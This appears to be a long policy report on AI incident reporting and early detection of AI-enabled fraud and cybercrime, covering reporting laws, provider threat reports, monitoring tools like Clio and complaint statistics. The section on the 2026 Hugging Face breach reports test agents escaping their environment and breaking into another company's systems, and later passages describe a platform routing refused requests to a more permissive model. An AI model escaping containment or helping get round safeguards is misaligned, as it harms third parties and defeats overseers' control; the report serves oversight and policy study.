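The federal process is newer and entirely voluntary. On 15 October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force named after the administration's term for advanced AI, held its first formal meeting. It put Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, in charge of building a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the meeting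 did not cover new laws or rules. The task force has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It has no statutory authority, according to Stan's earlier *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

| | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Developers of the most powerful models | A "serious incident", such as a death or disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay | No duty to publish |
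| California, SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | A "critical safety incident", covering catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No duty to publish |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A handful of frontier developers | Essentially the same as California | 72 hours | No duty to publish |
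| US federal process | AI companies, voluntarily | Still in design, but expected to include breaches, hacks and jailbreaks | None set | Guidance encourages it |

The guidance in the last row, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), appeared the day after the task force's meeting. It comes from NIST, NSA and CISA, three federal agencies that work on technical standards, intelligence and cybersecurity. It lists ten practices for companies that train or test advanced agents, and the last two are to notify the government and to share information publicly. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. A near miss is an event that stopped short of this but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

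These definitions leave out most AI misuse. If a criminal tells an agent to break into a bank and it obeys, that is not a control incident, because someone instructed it. The state laws target catastrophes and failures of the developers' own security and control, so a voice-cloning service that helped criminals rob 1,000 families would probably not have to report anything under them. Michael's system could cover more misuse, since people often jailbreak models to get help with something harmful.

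Victims might also report AI-powered attacks. On 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to do so, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays a Reuters story. Earlier experience with cyber incidents is discouraging. Congress passed a law on reporting them in 2022, but four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

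### The Hugging Face breach

In summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code for other developers. Nobody had told the agents to attack the company, so this was not AI misuse. The incident is still a useful test of the reporting rules because it was plainly serious and it isn't clear that any law required a report.

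California's law covers loss of control, but state officials said the breach did not meet the reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Fischer and Presta, writing on 30 November, found that no escape by an AI agent had clearly met that threshold so far. New York and Illinois have adopted much the same definition, so a similar breach in 2027 might not be reportable there either.

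OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the breach, but the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Whether the company had to notify anyone is disputed. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one involving death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. The breach arguably involved none of these. The European Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count, but its guidance is not binding. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the White House's new framework had no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that models cause before release.

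The public still learned a good deal because OpenAI published a technical report and allowed an outside investigation. According to GovAI, people learned of this and similar incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies attacked and the AI firms themselves. The compulsory systems do not seem to have revealed any of these incidents.

Other developers soon discovered and disclosed similar incidents of their own. A chart of these incidents by date of disclosure would therefore show a jump in the second half of 2026. Some of that increase may be real, since agents had become more capable, but much of it probably came from companies starting to look.

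### Would wider reporting help?

GovAI's brief recommends extending compulsory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of the most serious events, rules on which data developers must keep, and trial "safe harbour" arrangements that protect companies that report early and candidly. These changes would have covered the Hugging Face breach. They would help less with fraud, because criminals use many products that frontier developers do not make or see.

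In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) want incident reports from the whole AI supply chain, including businesses that build products on a model and businesses that use those products. Laws such as the RAISE Act identify the models they cover largely by the computing power and money spent on training, but a modest model can do serious damage if it has the right tools and enough autonomy. Matias and Zhang cite a University of Toronto demonstration in which publicly available models, running on local machines, powered a program that spread from device to device and changed its strategy as it spread. When someone runs an open model on their own computer, its developer cannot observe incidents and so cannot report them.

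A still broader approach would borrow from medicine, where regulators have long collected reports of "adverse events" after a drug or device goes on sale. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose a version for AI that would take reports from developers and ordinary users. This is attractive for early warning mainly because users may encounter harms that the developer never imagined. Gailmard and colleagues recommend making reports compulsory only for narrowly defined, severe events and voluntary for everything else. They argue that a broad or vague duty might lead companies to avoid taking part or to overwhelm the regulator with poor reports.

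I'd expect thin reports to be the bigger problem with reports from individuals.

A report that says only "AI voice scam, lost $4,000" can be counted, but nobody can check it or learn how the scam worked. A form long enough to collect those details will put off most victims. Matias and Zhang suggest making reports easier to file, and the best compromise may be a short form with a follow-up call to the few people who describe something unfamiliar. Health departments similarly phone patients after an alarm, but these calls require staff. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, lists how to triage incident information among the choices the state still has to make.

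Liability is the main deterrent to reporting for companies. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, observes that a candid report sets out what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it, which is the information a plaintiff or prosecutor wants. Federal policy has been mixed. In October the task force warned companies that it would not tolerate late notification. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a software company's news item and so a weak source, reports that in November the task force advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, describes a 3 December memo in which the Justice Department promised to investigate and prosecute AI misconduct.

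The November advice would not stop private lawsuits, even if agencies follow it. A 2015 law has given firmer protection to companies that share data on cyber threats, but that protection lapses on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). A company deciding this month whether to report a borderline event would have good reason to ask its lawyers first, which would delay any report.

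### Which reports could come early enough

Counts of database entries are unlikely to give early warning of misuse, because stories take time to reach the news and the numbers for any one harm are too small. In 2025, the AI Incident Database averaged one entry a month for chatbots and self-harm. If entries arrive independently at that rate, four or more will appear by chance in about one month in 50, so analysts might set an alarm at four. If the true rate then doubled, the alarm would go off in only about one month in seven. The counts are more useful as a minimum, once someone has removed the duplicates and composites. Analysts can also check them against better records where those exist, as with vehicle crashes.

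Mandatory reports under current laws will mostly cover disasters. They may arrive within days, but the deadline applies only to extreme events. A government can therefore learn very little about fraud from an absence of reports.

A single detailed report can be useful much earlier than a count. From the first good account of a new scam, banks can learn what to ask their customers, and analysts can learn which words to search for in complaints they already hold. Doctors' reports of unusual cases work this way in public health, which depends on someone reading the reports instead of only counting them. The OECD monitor is well suited to finding such accounts quickly because it processes the news every day, but a person would still have to pick out the unfamiliar ones.

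Near misses are the other promising source, because they can reveal a weakness before anyone is hurt and should be more common than disasters. The federal guidance encourages companies to share them, but only those in which an agent exceeded its instructions. A bank clerk who stops a transfer because a supposed grandson on the phone sounded slightly wrong has also witnessed a near miss, but none of the AI reporting laws requires the bank to report it.

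## What can AI companies and online platforms see first?

AI companies often hold the earliest evidence of misuse, since many criminals use a chatbot to prepare before they contact a victim. But the companies don't always recognise this evidence, because a request to translate a love letter looks much the same whether or not the sender is a scammer. In one recent case, an AI company began investigating only after a messaging service tipped it off. Companies' published reports help show how criminals work, but they cover selected cases and can't show whether misuse is rising.

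### From the first prompt to the payment

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network of ChatGPT accounts that very likely belonged to a scam operation in Cambodia. Its members posed as lovers, investment experts, gambling companies and police officers. OpenAI divides such scams into a "ping" (making contact), a "zing" (stirring up hope or fear) and a "sting" (taking the money). The network used ChatGPT throughout, translating conversations for WhatsApp and Telegram, inventing dating profiles, and forging passports, legal notices and trading screens.

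The table shows what each party can usually observe in a scam like this.

| Party | What it can observe | What it usually can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| AI provider | Requests for scripts, translations, personas and images | Whether anyone received the messages or paid |
| Messaging or social platform | New accounts that contact many strangers, and users' complaints | Which tool wrote the messages |
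| Telephone company | Numbers that make many short calls | What the callers said |
| Bank | A customer's first payment to an unfamiliar account | The conversation that led to it |
| Victim | The whole conversation, and the loss | Whether AI was involved, or who else is a victim |

Although the AI provider comes first in this sequence, OpenAI started its investigation after a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI does not explain what WhatsApp had noticed. One plausible reason the lead came from WhatsApp is that a platform can see one account approaching hundreds of strangers, which is suspicious in itself, unlike the translation requests the AI provider sees.

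OpenAI also found evidence that no bank or victim would have had. Members of the network used ChatGPT to write advertisements for "chatter" jobs with free flights and accommodation, and to keep records of workers' debts and fines. Some of the workers may have been trafficked. A sudden rise in such advertisements could be an early sign of fraud, because scam centres have to hire workers before those workers can contact victims, but nobody seems to have tested this.

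Some schemes use several companies' services, so no single company can see the whole scheme. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas run by Claude, Anthropic's model, talked to at least 25,000 people. Another company's model suggested replies for the real people the studio hired to make video calls, and an image-editing model produced the profile pictures. The apps hid their payment system during Apple's and Google's reviews.

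No individual chat revealed the fraud. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-playing service, and the charges appeared elsewhere in the app. To recognise the scheme, an investigator had to connect many accounts and learn what the apps told their users. Anthropic had the same difficulty with a Russian buyer of military goods, whose requests for supplier lists and price quotations were each routine.

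### People who ask whether something is a scam

Potential victims use chatbots too. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to carry them out. People make these checks millions of times a month. For every scam operation in the report, OpenAI found that ChatGPT had helped somebody recognise the scam.

Users who paste strange text messages into a chatbot may be the closest thing AI companies have to callers to England's NHS 111 helpline. They are describing a symptom, often before losing any money, and don't need to know whether AI wrote the message. A provider could group the messages by story, such as an unpaid toll or a relative under arrest, and look for stories that are new or suddenly common.

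A count of people asking chatbots to check suspicious messages would have the usual problems of helpline data. It would rise as more people adopted chatbots, or after a television programme recommended using them to check messages. It would also miss people who trust the scammer completely, since they would never ask. But fraudsters would find it harder to evade than a count of their own requests, because they can't control which messages their targets check.

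OpenAI found scammers telling ChatGPT to remove long dashes from its text, apparently to hide their use of AI from readers who had come to associate the dashes with it.

### How much time an early signal gives

Upstream signals are most valuable when criminals spend a long time preparing. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69 per cent had used Claude to develop tools, mostly malicious software. Only 6.5 per cent had used it to spread between machines inside a network they had already entered ("lateral movement"). For most of these accounts, Anthropic could therefore have seen some of the work before an intended victim had anything to notice.

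That advantage is shrinking as attackers use AI for more of the attack itself. Guru and colleagues saw tool development become less common between the first and second halves of the year, while activity inside victims' networks became more common. In one intrusion Anthropic investigated, the attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. CyberInsider's report on Google's third-quarter threat research describes a criminal who used a team of AI agents to build and launch a large password-stealing campaign in under six hours.

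A daily analysis like New York's would come too late to help the victims of a six-hour campaign, but it could protect the next targets if the attacker reused the method.

Attackers may also use someone else's credentials. Anthropic reports that one group stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it against other organisations for roughly three weeks. A monitoring program would at first register that activity as heavier use by an existing customer.

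### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's best-known disclosure concerns a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The company detected suspicious activity in mid-September 2025, spent about ten days establishing its extent, banned the accounts and notified affected organisations. It disclosed the campaign publicly on 13 November, about two months after detecting it. The trade site MSSP Alert reports that the group tried to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases, with AI agents doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

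This is good evidence that a provider can catch a serious operation from its own records. It is weaker evidence that a provider can do so quickly, because the two dates don't show when the campaign began. The two months before publication are also a poor measure of how long victims waited to be told, since Anthropic notified organisations privately. Other potential targets and other AI companies' customers had to wait until November for the public account.

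Counting techniques alone would probably not have revealed the campaign's importance. Guru and colleagues classified each account's activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. The espionage group used 30 techniques, well above the median of 16, but dozens of medium-risk accounts had a similar profile and some low-risk accounts used more than 30. The group was unusual because it had connected Claude to other software so that the model could carry out a long series of steps with little supervision, a practice the catalogue had no entry for.

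### What the companies publish

The major providers' reports resemble doctors' case reports more than surveillance data. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and the company says it chose the most notable and novel cases rather than typical misuse. Its earlier threat reports came out in March, August and November 2025, so outside analysts have no fixed interval to use for a baseline.

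OpenAI's reports often deal with a single kind of operation. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers Russian and Iranian propaganda. The Russians had set up a fake research centre in Latin America. Much of what it published was apparently genuine work by local staff who didn't know whom they were working for (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). An AI provider that read every prompt would therefore still have seen only part of the campaign.

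Google has an unusually wide view of AI misuse because it provides a leading model, runs large online services and owns Mandiant, a firm that organisations call in after a break-in. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, covers misuse of Google's Gemini and of other companies' tools. It describes attackers moving from simple prompts to groups of autonomous agents. The May edition drew on Mandiant's investigations as well as activity on Gemini. Mandiant's investigations can reveal attacks by criminals who never used a Google model, but only when a victim has noticed something and hired investigators.

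Counts of cases in successive reports are unreliable because they depend on what a company decides to discuss. Anthropic's September report contains five case studies of potentially dangerous biological research, and the company believes no private firm had previously published evidence of this kind. If so, a count of published cases would jump from zero to five. The five cases are also ambiguous, since Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

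The same report includes something closer to surveillance. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with certain state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Because the search covered a defined period and population, the company could repeat it and compare the results, which would reveal more about change than another five striking cases.

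### The Verizon data, and what a ban measures

The largest published set of figures on misuse of a chatbot for hacking comes from accounts that Anthropic banned. Verizon, the American telecommunications company, included one version in the 2026 edition of its annual Data Breach Investigations Report. Security Point Break (2026) summarises that version as covering 793 malicious actors, with the median actor seeking help with 15 techniques. Guru and colleagues analysed a slightly larger version of the same data, covering 832 accounts.

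Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 per cent in the first half of the year to 56.1 per cent in the second. The rating runs from 0 to 100 and combines the attacker's intent and skill, how much the model could help, and the actual or potential damage. They conclude that attackers are becoming more dangerous and that more of them are using AI.

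The increase in risk is plausible, because the techniques changed in the same direction, but we can't tell from the figures how much of it is real. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They also chose the 832 accounts from a larger number of banned accounts because these had left enough detail to analyse. This may over-represent people who use coding agents, whose long sessions leave a fuller record, and 80 per cent of the sample had used Anthropic's coding agent. The sample is even weaker evidence of the total number of attackers, since it excludes anyone Anthropic failed to catch.

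The number of accounts a company bans depends on its enforcement as well as on the amount of misuse. Suppose 10,000 accounts misuse a service in one year, and the company catches and bans 10 per cent of them, or 1,000. The next year, misuse falls by a fifth to 8,000 accounts, but a better detection program catches 20 per cent of them, so bans rise by 60 per cent to 1,600.

The number of banned accounts could be far above or far below the number of people responsible. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts. (Anthropic accuses Alibaba of using them to copy Claude's abilities, not to attack anyone.) In another case, a single account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers.

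Outside analysts could interpret bans better if they also knew how many accounts the company examined, when it changed its detection methods, and how much people were using the service. Mengesha and colleagues note that usage data are not public for most kinds of AI harm.

### Counting conversations without reading them

Providers can measure how people use their models without having staff read everybody's conversations. Anthropic described an early method, Clio, in December 2024. A model writes a short summary of each conversation, leaving out identifying details. A program then groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title and description. Clio discards groups that come from too few accounts and checks for any private information that remains. Analysts see the groups and their sizes.

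Clio forms its groups from the conversations themselves, whereas New York's program used preset syndromes, so Clio is better suited to noticing something unfamiliar. Anthropic reported that Clio had helped expose a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search results. The accounts' prompts were suspiciously alike, although no single conversation had broken the rules. The same approach might have helped with the dating apps, where thousands of supposedly separate personas had similar instructions.

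Later work has mostly used such methods to study ordinary activity. Anthropic's Economic Index, which began in February 2025, matches conversations to the tasks that make up different occupations. In September 2025, OpenAI and outside economists published a study in which automated classifiers sorted more than a million ChatGPT conversations by purpose, without anyone reading them. Figures like these can provide a measure of exposure that incident counts lack, such as how many people use a chatbot for relationship advice or to check a suspicious message.

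The privacy rules make small, new harms harder to see. In an invented example, a service has 100 million conversations a month and analyses one in every hundred. A new scam accounts for 2,000 of the 100 million, each from a different account, so about 20 enter the sample. If the rules hide any group with fewer than 50 accounts, analysts won't see the scam until it is two and a half times as large. The company could lower the threshold for a small safety team and keep the higher one for publication, which would give an earlier warning but weaken privacy somewhat.

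Trends are also hard to measure when a program creates new groups each month. "Romance messages" might split into two groups in June because the model described the messages differently. A provider would need fixed categories for known harms and a separate search for new harms.

AI companies cannot examine some conversations because they have agreed with certain business customers to keep no record of them. Anthropic excluded such customers from Clio. These agreements protect hospitals and law firms that have good reasons for secrecy, but they can also hide misuse. After Anthropic banned the developer of a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude, it found that the platform's users were still reaching Claude through partners with zero-retention agreements.

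### Models outside any provider's view

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. The developer then receives no prompts to analyse and has no accounts to ban. A company that rents out computers may notice heavy use of its machines, but it often can't tell whether a customer is using them to write a novel or ten thousand fraudulent emails.

Some people already combine company-hosted models with privately run ones. Anthropic found a Chinese defence researcher using Claude alongside a model on an internal network to build targeting software. Anthropic could see what the researcher asked Claude, but not any requests sent only to the internal model.

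Safeguards can move misuse to where a provider can't see it. The virology platform's developer programmed it so that requests Claude would refuse went to a more permissive competitor. If many criminals did the same, the provider with the strongest safeguards would record a fall in misuse while total misuse stayed the same or rose. An official who saw only that provider's figures might conclude that misuse was declining.

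Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much misuse takes place on open-weight models. A criminal who uses one still has to reach people through a telephone network or messaging service, and usually has to move money, so early warning of this misuse depends on the companies that handle the calls, messages and payments.

### Do shared signals speed up detection?

Each company sees only part of the activity, so sharing should help. Most published examples involve one company passing a lead to another, as WhatsApp did with the Cambodian network. Anthropic gave details of the dating apps to the other AI providers involved, and to Apple and Google. A direct lead can include enough context for the recipient to start an investigation, but the sender has to know which company to contact.

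The Global Signal Exchange is designed for larger volumes. Google founded it in October 2024 with the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, an industry-backed body, and the DNS Research Federation, which studies the internet's address system. Members contribute signals of fraud, such as the web addresses of fake shops, and can check other members' signals against their own records. This works well if criminals reuse an address, but it is less useful against a new scam story told from new accounts, which is what an early-warning system most needs to find.

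The Frontier Model Forum is a much smaller group, made up of leading AI developers. In March 2025 it announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats, and worrying new capabilities. One developer could then warn the others about a new way around safeguards. But the forum concentrates on severe dangers to public safety and national security, and banks and telephone companies are not members.

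There is little public evidence that either body speeds up detection. Counting the signals exchanged doesn't measure this, because a recipient may already know about the activity or may never use the signal. Measuring it would require knowing when the recipient got each signal and when its own systems first flagged the same activity. The individual cases don't include those dates either. OpenAI reports that a lead from WhatsApp prompted OpenAI's investigation, but not when the lead arrived or how long the network had been using ChatGPT by then.

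Sharing also doesn't guarantee that the misuse stops. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the virology platform's accounts and passed its findings to other affected AI companies and governments, but the operator returned within days.

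## Can fraud and crime statistics give early warning?

Fraud statistics come out too late to give early warning. The complaints and payment records behind them are more promising, because agencies and banks receive them every day. But victims often can't tell whether a criminal used AI, so a count of complaints that mention it will miss many cases, and it can rise simply because more people have heard of AI scams. Watching for changes in whom criminals target and how may work better, though these changes can also have causes other than AI.

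### What the FBI counted

In April 2026 the FBI published its first annual figures on the use of AI in cybercrime. They come from its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which takes complaints from the public. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* labels 22,364 complaints "AI Related", with losses of about $893 million. Those complaints accounted for about 2 per cent of the 1,008,597 complaints IC3 received in 2025 and 4 per cent of the $20.9 billion in losses.

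The label means only that a complaint refers to AI. Nobody has to confirm that AI was used. The trade site iTnews nevertheless described $632 million of investment losses as confirmed AI-assisted fraud in *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Some complainants may mention AI because the scam was about AI. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, told Congress in *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) that it has sued companies for exaggerating how much money customers could make with their AI products. A complaint about such a company would mention AI even if the product used none.

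Missed cases are probably a bigger problem. About 6 per cent of investment-fraud complaints mention AI, but only 0.5 per cent of complaints about business email compromise do (135 of 24,768). In that crime, someone poses as a manager or supplier to get a company to send money. The FBI notes that chatbots can quickly write convincing emails, but a well-written email looks much the same whether a person or a chatbot wrote it, so the victim has less to notice than in a fake video of a famous investor.

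Many victims of investment scams probably don't realise that AI was involved, since scam operations that AI companies have exposed used chatbots for routine translation and messages. The FBI says the gap between $632 million in AI-labelled investment losses and more than $8 billion in all investment losses demonstrates this, but it can't, because some of the other scams may not have involved AI. The size of the undercount in AI-labelled losses is unknown.

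Age differences are just as ambiguous. People aged 60 or over filed 20 per cent of all complaints but only 14 per cent of those labelled as involving AI. Criminals may use AI less often against older people, or older people may be less likely to suspect it.

The breakdown by type of crime covers only about 13,500 of the 22,364 AI-labelled complaints. The other 40 per cent have no type, compared with about a quarter of all complaints. Many of these may be too vague to classify, but an unfamiliar scam could also first appear among them because it fits no existing category, so it would be worth reading a sample.

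There is also no baseline, because the FBI did not use the label in 2023 or 2024. Analysts cannot compare two years until the 2026 figures appear, and by then news coverage of the first figures may have led more victims to mention AI.

### Deepfake investment scams

Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how many US residents lose money each year to online investment scams that use AI-generated video, images or voices. They started with all investment-fraud complaints to IC3, which rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. Losses rose from $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion. Only about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, and there was no such figure for 2024.

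They therefore turned to cryptocurrency investment fraud, in which criminals typically win a victim's trust over weeks and then recommend a fake trading platform. The FBI associates this kind of fraud with AI-generated media. The fraud accounted for about 42,000 complaints in 2024 and 62,000 in 2025. By one estimate, 4.8 per cent of fraud victims complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. To estimate the total number of victims, the researchers multiplied the complaints by about 20, which gave roughly 850,000 in 2024 and 1.24 million in 2025.

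They acknowledge that nobody can tell how many of these cases involved deepfakes. If they had multiplied only the complaints labelled as AI, they would have got about 87,000 victims for 2025, a fourteenth of their estimate.

Multiplying complaints by 20 also gives no more information about the trend than the complaints themselves. If 4.8 per cent of victims complained in both years, the number of victims rose by about half, as complaints did. But if the share who complained rose from 4.8 to about 7 per cent, the number of victims might not have risen.

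The researchers also needed to know how many scam attempts people had faced, to compare harm with exposure (a later section, "How can a rise in harm be told from a rise in use or publicity?", explains the method). They found that security companies had reported a fourfold rise in deepfakes detected worldwide between 2023 and 2024, and a 1,300 per cent rise in deepfake fraud attempts against contact centres between 2024 and 2025. Neither figure measures investment scams aimed at Americans. The number of American adults online, about 249 million, has barely changed and does not show how often criminals approach them.

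Mengesha and colleagues therefore call the trend "unclassifiable". The numbers of victims and attempts both probably increased, but the data can't show which grew faster. Their best guess is that attempts grew faster, which would mean people fell for a smaller share of them.

They were right not to go further. But an agency didn't need to know whether AI caused a 50 per cent rise in investment-fraud complaints before acting, because a rise that large deserves attention either way.

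### How many victims complain

The 4.8 per cent figure comes from *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021), which analysed American surveys from 2005, 2011 and 2017. Complaint rates barely changed between the surveys, which is encouraging for anyone using complaints to track trends, but they varied greatly by type of fraud. Around 20 per cent of victims of debt-relief fraud complained to an official body or a Better Business Bureau, compared with less than 1 per cent of people who bought a fraudulent weight-loss product.

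The surveys mostly covered small losses. The median loss in the 2017 survey was $100, according to the FTC's report on older consumers (2025). The average investment-fraud complaint to IC3 in 2025 involved more than $118,000, and someone who has lost that much may be far more likely to report it.

The FTC describes a study that matched customers named in nine of its fraud cases with complaints about the same companies. In cases with average losses under $1,000, 2.0 per cent of customers had complained, compared with 6.7 per cent in cases with larger average losses. But none of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, and losses of that size make up 93 per cent of the money people report losing.

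The FTC's estimates of total American fraud losses in 2024 run from $31.3 billion to $195.9 billion. The FTC reached the low figure by assuming that everyone who lost $10,000 or more reported it, and the high figure by assuming that reports captured only 6.7 per cent of losses of $1,000 or more.

Campaigners have applied a similar correction to AI fraud. Consumer Federation of America (2026) puts losses from AI-enabled scams at $6.3 billion. This equals the FBI's figure of $893 million multiplied by 7.1, the factor for under-reporting in the federation's *The Scam Economy*. That factor can account for victims who never complained, but not for those who complained without mentioning AI or for complaints that mentioned it wrongly.

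Complaints can still show where fraud is concentrated. Raval, an economist, compared complaints with lists of victims from four law-enforcement cases. There were far fewer complaints than victims, but complaint rates were higher in areas with more victims.

Changes over time are harder to interpret, partly because people can choose where to complain. Fraud reports to the FTC rose by about 15 per cent in 2025, from 2.6 million to 3 million. Over the same period, fraud and scam complaints to another federal agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, rose by 181 per cent, according to Americans for Financial Reform's *As Trump Administration Dismantles CFPB, Consumers Face Rising Scams*. That count comes from a campaign group, but if it is roughly right, at least one of the two series tracks the number of victims poorly.

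### When British reports and surveys disagree

Victim surveys avoid the reporting problem because a sample of people describe what has happened to them, whether or not they had told anyone. The UK's statistics office, the ONS, publishes results from one for England and Wales alongside the number of reports that reach official systems. The table shows how each measure changed in the year ending March 2025.

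| Measure | Fraud | Computer misuse (hacking and viruses) |
|---|---|---|
| Victim survey | Up 31%, to 4.2 million incidents | Down 32%, to 692,000 incidents |
| Public reports to Action Fraud, the national reporting service | Down 4%, to 299,046 | Up 36%, to 55,576 |
| Reports from Cifas, a fraud-prevention body | Up 10%, to 381,709 | – |
| Reports from UK Finance, the banking trade body | Down 2%, to 545,023 | – |

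An official who saw only the public's reports would have concluded that fraud was falling slightly and hacking was rising fast, but the survey showed fraud rising and hacking falling. The measures differ in scope, because the survey covers people in households while Cifas and UK Finance report frauds against their member organisations. Even so, ONS says the recorded figures are not a good guide to volumes or trends, because so many victims never report.

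The survey, however, is much slower. The detailed fraud results for that year came out on 26 March 2026 and covered crimes committed between April 2023 and February 2025. Headline estimates arrive sooner. The latest appeared in *Crime in England and Wales* (2026) on 22 October 2026, less than four months after the period ended. ONS estimated 4.5 million fraud incidents in the year ending June 2026, 11 per cent more than a year earlier. But interviewers ask about the previous 12 months, so some of the crimes date from the summer of 2024, and a scam that began in May 2026 would hardly affect the total. The interviews also ended too early to capture the rise in data breaches in autumn 2026.

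ONS's more detailed fraud tables, *Fraud and computer misuse in England and Wales appendix tables* (2026), came out the same day, but only for the year ending March 2026. The next set is due in October 2027.

The survey total is also an insensitive measure of AI scams. In 79 per cent of the fraud incidents in the 2025 results, the victim had no contact with the criminal. Many of these involved stolen card details. Scams that use cloned voices or chatbot romances fall within the remaining fifth, so they could multiply without changing the total much.

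British fraud reports will be hard to compare with earlier ones for the next year or so. On 4 December 2025 a new service, Report Fraud, replaced Action Fraud, and Cifas began to pass on every report that could amount to a crime, instead of only some. ONS expects this to affect future figures. A program that compared the new counts with the old baseline might raise an alarm even if fraud had not increased.

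### Complaints, payments and phone calls

The FBI's IC3 receives nearly 3,000 complaints a day, so the FBI can learn about a scam before its annual report comes out. The FBI issues alerts during the year, such as one in July 2025 about fake investment clubs on social media. The FTC also updates public charts of fraud trends through the year, using reports from its own website and nearly 180 other sources.

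Either agency could analyse the text of complaints every week, as New York's health department searches the reasons that patients give for emergency visits. Complaints labelled as involving AI averaged about 430 a week in 2025. If they arrived independently, chance alone would rarely move the weekly count by more than 15 per cent, so a real rise would soon be visible. Analysts would find it harder to explain the rise, because publicity can increase complaints just as a new criminal group can.

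It would therefore be better to search for the criminal's story, the organisation the caller claimed to represent and the payment method. Victims usually know these details but can only guess whether AI was used.

Prompt complaints also help in individual cases. The FTC describes an older person who wired $49,500 to a fake tech-support service in December 2024 and reported it quickly. The FBI contacted the receiving bank, which still held the money, and had the full amount frozen. FTC staff also call older people whose reports suggest that a scam is still under way.

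Banks and payment companies hear from many more victims than government agencies do. In Anderson's surveys, about 12 per cent of victims complained to one of these companies, and less than 1 per cent complained to a state or federal agency. But 84 per cent of investment-fraud complaints to IC3 in 2025 involved cryptocurrency. In these cases, the bank may see only a customer moving money to a legitimate exchange.

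Little of this information reaches the government directly. In 2025, Microsoft and two money-transfer companies, MoneyGram and Western Union, sent the FTC a combined 60,000 reports, about 2% of the 3 million fraud reports it received.

Telephone companies can detect bursts of short calls within hours, before anyone has lost money. The FTC works with an industry group that traces illegal calls back to the company that let them into the American network, and has sent warning letters to more than 30 such companies. These methods work only for scams that use phone calls. In the British survey, calls were the most common form of first contact, but only about 8 per cent of all fraud incidents, including those with no contact, began with one. In American reports for 2025, text messages were the most common form of contact, and scams that began on social media caused the largest losses.

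### Counting labels or watching for change

Agencies could also look for changes that AI ought to cause, whether or not anyone mentions it. The reasoning is mostly about cost. A scam attempt is profitable on average if

**chance that the target pays × average payment > cost of the attempt**

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one target in 100 pays and a personal conversation with each target costs $20 in wages. The criminal then needs an average payment of more than $2,000 to make a profit. If a chatbot reduces the cost to $1 per conversation, the average payment only needs to exceed $100. Criminals could then afford to pursue people with less money, and to work in languages that few criminals speak.

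An agency could therefore watch for more attempts, more small losses, more languages and new groups of victims. Reported losses so far don't fit this pattern. According to the FTC, most of the growth in reported American losses has come from people who lost more than $100,000, and the median loss reported by older adults rose from $650 in 2023 to $900 in 2024. AI may instead be making long, elaborate scams more convincing. But if analysts count both smaller and larger losses as signs of AI, a change in either direction will seem to confirm their theory. They need to write down which change they expect in which kind of scam before they look at the data.

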